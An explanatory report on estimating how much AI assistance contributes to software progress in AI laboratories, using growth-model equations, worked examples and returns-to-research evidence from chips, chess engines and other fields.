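# Separating AI's contribution to software progress from growth in researchers and experiment compute

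## Software progress and what goes into it

Companies train large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, by having chips process a vast body of text and other data and adjust the model's numerical weights until its output improves. The amount of calculation this takes is the model's training compute. Using more of it is the familiar way to make a model more capable, but companies can also use it more efficiently. When the field replaced the LSTM, an older network design, with the Transformer, which today's language models use, it got more capability from the same amount of calculation. Carefully filtering the training data has a similar effect. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, defines software progress as the reduction in training compute needed to reach the same capability when algorithms or data improve.

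### Algorithmic efficiency

The usual measure of the saving is algorithmic efficiency, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If half the compute is enough, efficiency has doubled. Suppose a model takes 900 units of compute to train today and efficiency triples every year. A company can train an equally capable model with 300 units after one year and 100 after two. If it still uses 900 units after two years, it gets a better model, one that would have taken 8,100 units with the original methods. Researchers call those 8,100 units effective compute.

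Cunningham and colleagues give the real example of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The training time needed to match it at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5x a year. They offer this only as a simple yardstick. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and skill at predicting text differs from skill at useful work. Estimates for language models in general are several-fold a year, with very wide margins of error.

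"Algorithmic" is slightly misleading, because much of the gain may come from data. Epoch AI gives the example of distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the capability of its teacher, BERT, for about 3% of the training compute. This counts as a thirtyfold gain in efficiency only because the usual tally leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation also does little to help a company surpass the best existing model, since someone has to train the teacher first.

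Some methods save proportionally more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Epoch AI calls these gains scale-dependent. If a company adopts one of these methods and keeps enlarging its training runs, its measured efficiency will rise year after year even if it discovers nothing new. Part of what looks like better software is then the result of larger training runs.

### Where the compute goes

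Strictly, training compute covers only the runs that produce released models, a small part of the compute a laboratory uses. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5.

Most of the remaining 90% is experiment compute, meaning research runs whose results guide development but whose weights the company never releases. This includes what engineers call "derisking runs", which prepare for a final run and which Epoch AI excludes from its figures for final training. The 90% also includes generating synthetic data, where a model writes text for another model to learn from, though this could arguably be counted as training.

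The size of a model's final training run is a poor guide to how much research went into the model, because final runs and research budgets need not grow together. OpenAI had raised training compute by around 100x with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, but Epoch AI finds that GPT-5 broke this pattern and used less than GPT-4.5.

Research inference compute is the newest of these uses. Inference means running a finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. A laboratory uses inference compute for research when it runs its own model to write the code for an experiment or to search for the fault in a failed training run. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much compute laboratories use this way. The gap is unfortunate because this is the compute AI systems use to do research work.

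### What researchers do with experiments

To find out whether a new mixture of training data helps, a researcher has to train one small model with it and one without, compare them, and repeat the comparison at larger sizes, where the advantage often disappears. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, on the many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other ideas may help only at large scale. Training a model to reason at length before it answers would plausibly have been wasted effort on a model as small as GPT-2, but it became very important for much larger models. A laboratory that tested ideas only on small models would therefore keep some bad ones and discard some of its best.

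Companies buy more experiment compute and hire more researchers at the same time because a shortage of chips leaves researchers waiting for results, and a shortage of researchers leads to poorly chosen experiments. It is unknown how far one can substitute for the other. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate this from changes in relative prices was inconclusive.

Commercial success pays for the expansion, as companies use revenue from more capable models to buy more chips for the next round of research and training. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. With inputs growing even roughly that fast, one would expect a good deal of progress even if AI had never helped with research.

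### Why ideas can get harder to find

How much progress to expect depends on whether each discovery keeps taking the same amount of effort. Later discoveries will probably take more, because researchers tend to pick the easy improvements first and some improvements have a ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues mention the kernel, the low-level program that carries out a model's arithmetic on a chip. A kernel that already runs at 50% of its possible efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

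A team might find ten improvements in its first year, each worth 12%, which together roughly triple efficiency. In the second year, with the obvious ideas gone, the same team working just as hard might find only five, and efficiency would rise by less than 1.8x. To get back to ten, the company might have to double the team, and then enlarge it again the year after. A chart of efficiency would show steady progress but not the yearly growth in the team needed to sustain it.

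Earlier discoveries can also make later ones easier. For example, a more efficient training method reduces the compute each experiment needs, and a good tool helps with problems its inventor never considered. Whether discoveries get easier or harder overall is an empirical question. Cunningham and colleagues cite work on industries from agriculture to semiconductors in which they clearly got harder, so that steady growth needed ever more research effort. Studies of software and AI algorithms suggest the same, at least when they exclude AI's contribution to its own development.

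Research effort here combines researchers, experiment compute and research inference compute into a single quantity, with weights based on each one's share of spending.

### What a capability index measures

Efficiency is hard to observe from outside because companies rarely publish how much compute they used. Test scores are public, and most claims that AI is speeding up start from them. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, and it is useful only for a short time, because once the best models get nearly everything right, their scores are too close to compare. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks (41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*) into one scale. Since many models have been scored on several of the same benchmarks, a statistical model can estimate which benchmarks are harder and place old and new systems on the same scale.

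The technique comes from educational testing, where pupils who sat different exams need comparable marks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assigns each AI model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast the expected score changes around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of about 145, but as a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI sets the scale by convention, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

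The index is calculated only from benchmark scores, not compute, so a model that improved through better methods can get the same score as one that improved through a much larger training run. A rise in the index therefore mixes software progress with growth in training compute, and sometimes with special preparation for the tests. Separating these also requires knowing each model's training compute, and public estimates are uncertain for models since 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses the common scale both to estimate algorithmic improvement and to look for sudden accelerations of the kind that automated AI research might produce. Finding an acceleration is easier than explaining it, because an explanation requires information about inputs that benchmarks don't contain.

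### AI or investment

Epoch AI found strong evidence of faster progress in three of the four capability measures it examined, seemingly driven by reasoning models. Such a speed-up could come from AI systems doing additional research or from companies adding people and chips. The independent research organisation METR, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), attributed most of a rough doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress to AI, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

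The growth rate of software progress is not enough to determine how much AI has contributed. If ideas are getting harder to find and a company's hiring has slowed, progress should slow too, so a constant rate may mean that AI has made up the difference. A rising rate doesn't prove that AI has taken over some of the work, because a company that sharply increased its staff and its stock of chips could see the same rise without AI assistance.

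Workplace evidence helps, but it measures only uplift, which is how much more a person or team gets done with AI than without it. Kwa (2026), writing as a METR researcher, applies the term to a researcher's total effective output and warns against inferring it from the volume of code. Anthropic's contributors merged 8x as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but coding is only part of the job. If a researcher spends half her time on code and AI makes that half ten times faster, she finishes the whole job in 55% of the time, an uplift of about 1.8x. Gains in speed can also exceed gains in value. In METR's (2026) survey on AI tool use, the median respondent reported working 3x as fast, while median estimates of the change in the value of the work ranged from 1.4x to 2x. Even if researchers did accomplish twice as much, research effort would not double without more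 experiment compute.

AI and money are also not entirely separate. If revenue from a better model pays for next year's chips, AI has in a sense contributed to next year's progress. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as an economic feedback loop, distinct from the loop in which AI improves algorithms directly. The distinction is worth keeping because chips have to be manufactured and powered, wherever the money for them comes from.

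### Why the answer matters

A company that makes progress by hiring researchers and buying chips will sooner or later run short of capable people, chips or willing investors. Progress produced by AI systems can build on itself, because a better model can speed up the research that leads to the next one. Cunningham and colleagues show that this feedback accelerates progress without any outside growth in human labour or compute only if it is strong enough to outrun the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. An intelligence explosion therefore need not follow, although the mathematician I. J. Good thought in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set one off.

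They provisionally put the threshold at a 15% increase in the productivity of AI research for each additional point on the ECI. Their rough estimate of the increase since coding agents arrived is about 9% per point, and it appears to be rising. This gap is weak evidence of safety. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

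AI might also speed up only one part of the work, in which case progress would accelerate and then stall. For example, a training process might have two necessary stages that use equal amounts of compute. Even if AI cut the compute needed for one stage to almost nothing, the total would fall by no more than half. Further progress would then depend on the stage AI had not learned to improve.

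## How to adjust progress for research inputs

The standard method for separating AI research output from research inputs comes from economists' work on growth. Many growth models of the early 1990s implied that having more researchers would permanently raise a country's growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts this. In his model, long-run growth depends on how fast research effort grows, and ultimately on population growth, rather than on the size of the effort. Cunningham and colleagues apply the same model to AI, replacing economic productivity with algorithmic efficiency.

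### The equation of motion

Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency and R for research effort. Their growth rates, g_A and g_R, are the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors: 1.10 for 3x a year, 0.69 for 2x, zero for no growth. Logarithms are convenient because growth factors multiply while their logarithms add. The model is a single equation:

g_A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

The constant c only sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much progress speeds up when a company puts in more effort today. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort doubles the growth rate. Economists usually expect λ to be below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, an effect called "stepping on toes".

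The exponent β (beta) determines how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same effort yields half the growth rate once efficiency has quadrupled. If β is zero, past discoveries don't affect the growth rate, and if it is negative, they raise it. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, recommend the equation wherever exponential growth in research inputs should produce exponential growth in the output, perhaps after a period of adjustment.

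Taking logarithms of both sides and looking at how they change over time gives a more useful version:

rate of change of log g_A = λ·g_R − β·g_A

Increasing research effort raises the growth rate of efficiency, but using up the easy ideas lowers it considerably. With β at 0.5, a company that was tripling its efficiency every year and then froze its research effort would be growing at only about 2x a year twelve months later.

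### The steady growth path

When the push and the drag are equal, efficiency grows at a constant rate. Setting the left-hand side to zero gives

g_A / g_R = λ/β = r

where r is the returns to research, the percentage rise in efficiency that a one per cent rise in effort eventually yields. If r is 1, effort that grows 3x a year sustains efficiency growth of 3x a year. If r is 0.5, the same effort sustains only 1.7x. This is a convenient result, because on a steady path an analyst can find r by dividing one growth rate by another, without knowing λ, β or c.

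Growth can be steady even when it depends on increases in inputs that cannot continue. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* describes stable US growth as a temporary state in which rising education and research intensity have kept growth above its long-run rate. Jones warns in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that growth at the frontier could therefore slow markedly. AI companies are a more extreme case because their research inputs are growing far faster.

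### Combining researchers and compute

Research effort has no natural unit, and adding researchers to chips requires weights. A company that spends its money well will shift it between the two until the last dollar buys the same amount of effort either way. Suppose it spends $40 million a year on researchers and $60 million on experiment compute. One per cent more researchers costs $400,000 and one per cent more compute costs $600,000. Because a dollar buys equal effort in both places, the extra compute must add 1.5 times as much effort as the extra researchers. If one per cent more of both adds one per cent to the total, the researchers account for 0.4% and the compute for 0.6%. These are the two cost shares, so the growth of effort is an average weighted by spending:

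g_R = S_L·g_L + S_E·g_E

Here L is the number of researchers, E is experiment compute, and each S is a cost share. If the company doubles its researchers and quadruples its experiment compute in a year, g_R is 0.4 × 0.69 + 0.6 × 1.39 = 1.11, or 3.0x a year.

The derivation assumes that doubling every input doubles effort. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this assumption loses no generality, because effort is only an index and λ accounts for any departure from it.

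When headcounts and chip counts are secret but total spending is known, analysts can instead estimate effort growth by dividing the growth in spending by the change in input prices. Suppose researchers' pay rises 20% over the year and the price of compute falls 30%. The company's research spending then grows about 2.6x, while the weighted price of its inputs falls 13%. Dividing 2.6 by 0.87 again gives effort growth of 3.0x.

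The estimate of effort growth depends heavily on the price index. Studies of whole economies often divide research spending by researchers' wages, a method Erdil and colleagues discuss. For this company, that method would give effort growth of only 2.2x because it leaves out the falling price of compute. Cunningham and colleagues know of no ready-made index that suits AI research, where compute prices fall quickly and wages do not. Even a good index might overstate effort if a company that doubles its spending has to hire less productive people.

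### Solving for AI's contribution

To include AI assistance in the equation, from here on let R count only human researchers and experiment compute, with cost shares that add up to one. Let M, the AI multiplier, be the factor by which AI assistance increases their research effort, so that total effort is M·R. If M is 2, the company gets as much research done as it would with twice the researchers and twice the experiment compute but no AI assistance.

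With M included, the push on the growth rate becomes λ·(g_M + g_R). Rearranging gives

g_M = (rate of change of log g_A + β·g_A)/λ − g_R

The fraction is the growth in total effort needed to produce the observed progress. Subtracting the growth in human and hardware effort leaves the part AI must have supplied, if the model is right and R includes every input other than AI.

g_M measures growth in AI's contribution, not its level. If AI doubled a company's research effort two years ago and still doubles it today, g_M is zero over that period. Finding the level requires adding up the growth since a date when AI did very little.

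### Three worked examples

In each example λ and β are both 0.5, so r is 1. The company starts on a steady path, with effort and efficiency both growing 3x a year. The table shows growth rates at a given moment, expressed per year.

| Case | At the change | One year later | Three years later | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and hardware effort slows to 2x a year, AI makes up the difference | 3.0x | 3.0x | 3.0x | 3x |
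| The same slowdown without AI | 3.0x | 2.6x | 2.2x | 2x |
| Human and hardware effort speeds up to 6x a year, no AI | 3.0x | 4.2x | 5.6x | 6x |
| AI doubles research effort once | 4.7x | 3.8x | 3.2x | 3x |

Suppose a company slows its hiring and chip purchases, so that human and hardware effort grows only 2x a year, but efficiency keeps tripling annually. The rate of change of log g_A is zero, and g_M is 0.5 × 1.10/0.5 − 0.69, or 0.41, so the AI multiplier must be growing 1.5x a year. After three years the multiplier is about 3.4 times its starting value, but a log-scale chart of efficiency shows the same straight line as before the slowdown.

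Higher spending can speed up software progress without any help from AI. If the company raises the growth of its human and hardware effort to 6x a year, efficiency growth reaches about 4.2x after one year and tends towards 6x. The rise is gradual because efficiency growth depends on the amount of effort, which takes time to build up.

An analyst who saw only the rise from 3x to 4.2x might well credit AI. Adjusting for spending but ignoring that growth was still speeding up would understate AI's contribution. At the one-year mark, g_A is 1.425 and its logarithm is rising at 0.184 a year. The full formula gives (0.184 + 0.712)/0.5 − 1.792, which is zero, correctly showing no growth in AI's contribution. Omitting the 0.184 gives −0.37, which would wrongly imply that AI's help was shrinking by about 30% a year.

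**A single doubling.** A new AI tool doubles research effort once, while human and hardware effort keeps growing 3x a year. Because λ is 0.5, doubling effort multiplies g_A by the square root of 2, from 1.10 to 1.55, raising efficiency growth to about 4.7x a year. Growth then falls to about 3.8x after one year and 3.2x after three, because the company is using up ideas faster. The tool is still doubling research effort during this decline, though it can look as if it has stopped working.

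The company keeps what it gained in the meantime. Its efficiency is 38% higher after one year than it would have been without the tool, 78% higher after three, and eventually twice as high. In general, a one-off multiplier of M raises the level of efficiency by a factor of M^r but does not change its long-run growth rate.

An analyst can recover the doubling from two snapshots, one taken just before the tool arrived and one a year later. Between them, g_A rose by a factor of 1.20 and efficiency by a factor of 4.14. Multiplying 1.20 by the square root of 4.14 gives about 2.45, and squaring that gives a roughly sixfold rise in total effort. Human and hardware effort tripled, so AI accounts for the remaining factor of 2.

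### Where to count research inference compute

Research inference compute is hard to classify in this scheme, because a company buys it like any other input but uses it to run AI. Cunningham and colleagues treat it as a third input, K, with its own cost share. The formula for g_M above leaves this compute out of R, and so attributes all the progress it produces to AI.

Counting research inference compute as an input reduces the growth left to attribute to AI. In the earlier example, the company's efficiency triples while its human and hardware effort doubles, which leaves 1.5x. If research inference compute averages 10% of the company's research spending over the year and grows tenfold, counting it raises the log growth of effort to 0.9 × 0.69 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.85, or about 2.3x a year. The growth left to attribute to AI then falls to 1.3x.

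If R excludes inference compute, the comparison is with a company that has the same researchers and experiment compute but no AI assistance. If R includes it, the comparison is with a company that has bought the same additional inference chips but still runs last year's models on them, so only the improvement in the models counts as AI's contribution.

Neither comparison accounts for what else the money spent on inference could have bought. If inference takes 20% of research spending, a company that didn't use AI could have spent 25% more on researchers and experiments. Compared with spending the same budget that way, an AI multiplier of 1.5 would be worth only 1.2 (1.5 divided by 1.25), assuming the company could hire the extra people and get the extra chips at current prices.

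If the question is whether AI systems are doing the research, it seems right to leave inference compute out of R, since the work would not get done without the AI. The narrower figure, which includes inference compute in R, is more useful for judging whether progress can feed on itself, because models can improve without more chips. A claim about AI's contribution is hard to interpret unless it says which comparison it makes.

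Cunningham and colleagues also separate the quantity of AI from its quality. They model effective AI labour as K·C^γ, where C is model capability and γ (gamma) converts quality into quantity. Estimates from 2023, which they consider out of date, imply that a one-point increase on the Epoch Capabilities Index has the same effect as roughly 16–35% more inference compute. At a cost share of 10%, that increase would raise total research effort by only 1.5–3%.

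Growth figures for AI inference are of little use without its actual share of research spending. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. If inference had gone from 0.1% of all research spending to 10%, with everything else unchanged, research effort measured by cost would have risen by about 11%. If it had gone from 0.01% to 1%, the rise would have been about 1%. A company still learning to use a new tool may get far more from it than it pays, in which case cost shares understate the tool's value.

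### How well the method holds up

The estimated AI multiplier depends heavily on r. In the first example, it nearly doubles every year if r is 0.8 instead of 1. If r is 1.5, it grows by only 4% a year, and human and hardware effort explains almost all of the software progress.

Dividing growth rates gives r exactly only on a steady path. Erdil and colleagues show that this shortcut can also work when inputs rise less regularly if λ is large, but can be far off if λ is small. For one chess engine, it gave an r about three times as high as a fuller statistical fit did. Cunningham and colleagues think the shortcut is reasonable for the past because AI algorithms have improved smoothly. They don't expect it to hold if AI feedback becomes strong, and they list measuring r away from the steady path as future work.

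When growth is speeding up or slowing down, one needs separate values for λ and β rather than r alone. Suppose growth in efficiency jumps from 3x to 4.7x a year, as in the third example. If λ is 0.5, AI must have doubled research effort. If λ is 1, AI must have raised it by only 41%, and if λ is 0.25, AI must have quadrupled it. All three values of λ are compatible with an r of 1.

Ordinary data are rarely enough to estimate the equation's parameters. There are three unknowns (λ, β and c), so estimating them takes at least four observations of efficiency, and more if the data are noisy. The larger difficulty is that research inputs and outputs tend to grow together. If both grow exponentially, the data determine only the ratio of λ to β, not their individual values.

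Erdil and colleagues illustrate this with productivity in the United States from 1948 to 2014. The correlation between productivity and the number of researchers was 0.974, which made the 67 yearly observations equivalent to about three for telling λ and β apart. They estimated λ at 1.33 (standard error 0.82) and β at 5.42 (standard error 2.51). They could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the number of researchers, as measured, had no effect on progress. It almost certainly had some effect, but the reason to believe so has to come from outside these data. Uneven growth in inputs would help separate the two exponents, but it also makes the simple division unreliable.

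The acceleration term is another weak point because it depends on changes in an uncertain growth rate. If λ is 0.5 and measured efficiency growth rises from 3.0x to 3.3x a year, the acceleration alone adds about 18% a year to the apparent growth of the AI multiplier. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency are far too imprecise to detect such a change reliably. Errors in the growth rate itself also matter. In the first example, if efficiency had really grown 2.5x a year and the rest of the measured gain came from larger training runs, the AI multiplier would be growing 1.25x a year instead of 1.5x.

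The accuracy of cost shares as weights depends on the company's spending decisions. A company that cannot buy all the chips it wants at the going price will have too little compute, and compute's share of its budget may understate how much an extra chip would help. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the shares are still informative because they reflect what the company believes about the value of each input. If the correct weights for the company with the $100 million budget were 0.6 for researchers and 0.4 for compute, instead of 0.4 and 0.6, its effort would have grown 2.6x a year instead of 3.0x. The method would then have understated the yearly growth of the AI multiplier by a factor of 1.15.

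Anything missing from R also ends up in M. An analyst who counts researchers but leaves out experiment compute will credit AI with whatever the extra experiments achieved. Progress from ideas that a company picks up from published research or competitors will also be credited to AI. Counting the whole field's researchers would account for some of these ideas, but Erdil and colleagues warn that in a young field a narrow count of inputs can grow much faster than a broad one because it starts from a smaller base. They add that money tends to flow into research that already looks promising. Some of the apparent effect of effort on progress may therefore be the effect of expected progress on effort, and they found no convincing way to correct for this.

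AI can also distort the estimate of r itself. In the first example, the AI multiplier M grows 1.5x every time efficiency triples, so M could be rising with efficiency, in proportion to A^0.37. The data would then look the same as in a world without AI assistance where ideas get harder to find more slowly, with a β of 0.32 instead of 0.5. An analyst with data only from those years would see human and hardware effort growing steadily at 2x and efficiency at 3x, and would divide efficiency's growth rate by effort's to get an r of 1.58. Putting that r back into the formula gives a g_M of zero, even though AI supplied more than a third of the growth in research effort. To avoid this, an analyst has to estimate r from fields or periods in which AI did little of the research.

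## Computer chips, chess engines and image recognition

Few fields in which people did nearly all the research have good records of both research effort and results. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known search for such records and covers industries, products and individual firms.

### Computer chips

Their main example is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip density since the early 1970s is close to a straight line on a log scale, but that doesn't mean the industry did about the same amount of research every year.

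Bloom and colleagues estimated research effort from research spending. A dollar bought more of a scientist's time in 1971 than in 2014, so they divided each year's spending by the wages of highly educated workers. This gives an effective number of researchers, which is how many people the whole budget could have hired at that year's pay. It counts money spent on equipment as if it had gone on salaries.

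"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines research productivity as the growth rate of output divided by the effective number of researchers. Chip density grew at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014, but the number of researchers needed to double it rose more than 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by the same factor, or nearly 7% a year, halving about every ten years.

The value of r for chips is very high, even though effort rose 18-fold. In logarithms, density grew by 0.35 a year and effort by only 0.067, so simple division gives an r of about 5. Ideas did get harder to find, since β is above zero, but 1% more effort eventually raised density by about 5%.

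If research output is proportional to the number of researchers (a λ of 1), the factor of 18 implies that a team of the 1971 size would need 36 years to double the density of 2014. A team that had stayed at that size would have doubled density faster than that, because it would not have reached the density of 2014 and would still have had easier ideas to work on. The equation of motion implies that it would have achieved about ten doublings over the 43 years instead of 21, and would have been doubling density every eight years by the end.

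Bloom and colleagues found rising effort and falling research productivity in every area they studied, including crop yields and medicine. The blog Nintil cites a follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund (2020) that applied the same method outside the United States. But r varies widely, from 5 for chips to about 0.27 for the US economy as a whole. The figure for the economy measures output by total factor productivity, which is how much the economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. Total factor productivity grew 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014, while research effort grew 5.15% a year. Given this range, there is unlikely to be a universal value of r that could be applied to AI.

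### Chess engines and other software

Software is a closer comparison, and Erdil and colleagues had unusually good data for Stockfish, an open-source chess engine updated frequently since 2013. Chess engines have Elo ratings, which rise as they beat stronger opponents. Faster hardware also raises an engine's rating by a known amount, so researchers can convert a rating gain from better code into the hardware speed-up that would have had the same effect. A gain of about 100 Elo points is equivalent to doubling efficiency.

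The measure of effort was the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, a platform on which many computers play games to check whether a proposed change makes Stockfish stronger. This is much closer to experiment compute than to a count of researchers. The data consisted of 255 efficiency measurements and daily test counts.

They fitted a version of the equation of motion that includes random variation, choosing the parameter values that made the observed history most likely. The model had to allow for sudden jumps because Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020, when it adopted a small neural network for judging positions. They estimated λ at 0.39 (standard error 0.08), β at 0.48 (0.07) and r at 0.83 (0.15). Dividing the annual growth in efficiency (55%) by the annual growth in tests (23%) would have given an r of 2.4.

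With an r of 0.83, effort growing 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. If the fit is right, the gap between 0.83 and 2.4 means that Stockfish was improving much faster than its testing could support in the long run, and its efficiency growth should slow.

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues knew little more than the total improvement over a long period. The fields were computer vision, which here mainly means recognising what is in an image; reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error and progress means needing fewer trials; SAT solvers, which work out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once; and linear programming, which finds the best plan under fixed constraints. They measured effort in each field by counting the different authors who had published papers on it.

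| Field | Gain in efficiency | Estimated r | Uncertainty | r by simple division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, 2013–2024 | 55% a year | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | 2.4 |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | doubled every 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | doubled every 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | doubled every 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
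| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | doubled every 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

The ranges in the last four rows are 90% intervals from a Bayesian estimate. Erdil and colleagues started by allowing r to lie almost anywhere between 0.03 and 37.5, then narrowed this range considerably using a single observation per field. One observation cannot show whether the equation fits the field, and the results are sensitive to the starting assumptions. Those assumptions treated steady exponential growth as the typical case, which probably helps explain why the vision estimate is so close to simple division.

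The SAT figure is the least reliable. Its two-year doubling time comes from the usual doubling time for hardware and a published remark that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

### When r is above or below one

Whether r is above or below 1 matters if AI systems take over the research. Suppose they do all of it on a fixed stock of chips, and each doubling of algorithmic efficiency lets those chips do the work of twice as many researchers. The extra effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while the loss of easy ideas divides it by 2^β. If r is above 1, λ is larger than β, so each doubling comes sooner than the last and growth is hyperbolic, meaning faster than any exponential. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. With the Stockfish values, the growth rate would fall by about 6% per doubling.

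The condition is stricter if research also needs experiments. If researchers account for 40% of research effort and experiment compute for 60%, doubling the number of AI researchers falls well short of doubling research effort. If experiment compute stays fixed and each experiment needs as much of it as before, r would have to exceed 2.5 for progress to accelerate. Of the table's central estimates, only the one for SAT solvers is that high.

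The data do not establish whether r for software research is above or below 1. Erdil and colleagues could not statistically distinguish the Stockfish estimate from 1, and the interval for computer vision includes values above and below 1. The value 1 has no special importance for dividing credit between AI and other inputs. Growth in researchers and compute accounts for similar amounts of progress whether r is 0.9 or 1.1, even though the two values imply very different futures for fully automated research.

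### AI research over five decades

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, studied AI research as a whole. They counted the people employed in the United States as computer systems analysts or computer scientists. To measure computing capital, they converted yearly US investment in computers into calculations per second at that year's prices and subtracted depreciation. They compared these inputs with the number of AI papers and patents, chess ratings, and scores in language modelling and image recognition. They also built an index of the best results on 8,858 combinations of task and dataset.

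Computing capital has a weight of 0.2 and researchers have a weight of 0.8. These weights come from the US research and development services industry, where employees received about 80% of value added in 2017. Because the weights came from outside the AI data, only the overall level of each output curve had to be fitted.

With a weight of 0.2, computing capital that doubles every two years contributes one doubling of output every ten years. Douglas and Verstyuk found that papers and patents grew at that rate over the full period. Growth in the workforce should have added to output on top of the contribution from computing. Across all the output measures, the model accounted for between 66% and 93% of the variation. Series that all rise steadily tend to fit one another well, so this fit is weaker evidence for the model than it appears.

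The benchmark measures doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, far faster than papers and patents. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that computing for AI grew faster than computing in general, which their capital series would not capture. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, had revenue equal to 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022. This explanation is plausible, but better algorithms could also account for some of the gap, and the study cannot show how much.

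It also does not give an estimate of r, because the model has no term for ideas getting harder to find. It is mainly useful here as a warning about weights. With compute weighted at 0.2 instead of 0.6, the company that doubled its researchers and quadrupled its experiment compute would have raised its research effort only 2.3x instead of 3.0x. An analyst who applied the weights for research in general to a company that spends heavily on chips would leave too much progress unexplained, and might credit the unexplained part to AI.

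### Weak points in the estimates

Each of these studies uses a stand-in for research effort. A stand-in that is always too large by the same factor does not distort the results, because only growth matters, as Douglas and Verstyuk note of their own broad counts. An error that changes over time does distort them. For example, dividing research spending by graduates' wages does not give a constant unit of research, because a college graduate of 1949 differs from one of 2015.

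In computer vision, the estimate of r could be too high or too low. It counts people who wrote papers involving both vision and deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks. The simple division in the table implies that their number grew about 1.9x a year over the decade. Few people worked on deep learning in 2012, so much of this growth probably came from researchers switching to it from other methods. A count of all vision researchers would have grown more slowly and given a higher r.

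The count also leaves out experiment compute. The training compute of leading models grew fourfold a year between 2010 and 2022, according to figures that Douglas and Verstyuk cite. If experiment compute grew as fast and made up 60% of research effort, effort would have grown 3.0x a year. This correction alone would lower r from 1.45 to about 0.85, taking it below 1.

A stand-in should at least help to explain progress, and the Stockfish tests do. If they had no effect on progress, a relationship this strong would appear by chance only about 0.4% of the time. For the US economy the corresponding figure is 13%, and Erdil and colleagues conclude that this casts substantial doubt on the published estimate of r. If we assume that research has some effect, the US data do give a fairly precise r of 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06.

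The US series rise too steadily to separate λ from β, and older studies, many of which measured output in patents, don't help much. A table in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists estimates of λ from 0.10 to 0.85 and of β from below zero, where past ideas make progress easier, to about 1, where they make it much harder.

Stockfish is the exception because its testing rose and fell unevenly while its efficiency kept growing. Its λ of 0.39 means that doubling the number of tests raises the growth rate of efficiency at that moment by only about 31%. Erdil and colleagues cite a review of earlier estimates, which also found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra effort. But a λ for chess testing may be a poor guide to AI laboratories, where researchers choose and interpret far more varied experiments.

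Another problem is the choice of output unit. In Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentator objected to treating exponential growth as the natural baseline. After about 25 doublings of chip density, the next doubling adds tens of millions of times as much density as the first did, so it unsurprisingly takes more researchers. If output were measured in doublings, chip growth would be linear, and the same research would appear to have steeply diminishing returns.

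Erdil and colleagues would choose a unit in which output grows exponentially when research effort does. Chip density behaved this way, but Elo ratings do not suit the equation directly, so the researchers converted them into efficiency. More than one unit can satisfy this rule. Halving a transistor's width quadruples the number that fit on a chip, so measuring width instead of density halves the growth rate and reduces r from about 5 to about 2.5.

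The choice of unit does not affect the AI multiplier as long as the analyst measures both progress and r in the same unit. Measuring transistor width instead of density halves both numbers, so the growth in effort needed to explain the progress stays the same. The unit matters when someone borrows r from another field or compares it with 1. An r of 5 for chip density therefore does not mean that AI algorithms are likely to have an r of 5, or that chip research was close to a runaway acceleration.

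The data can be unreliable even when the unit is well chosen. Productivity in China from 1978 to 2004 grew 3.6% a year according to one published series and roughly zero according to another, mostly because the two use different estimates of China's output in 1978. An analyst who divided these rates by the same growth in research effort would get a substantial r from the first series and an r near zero from the second.

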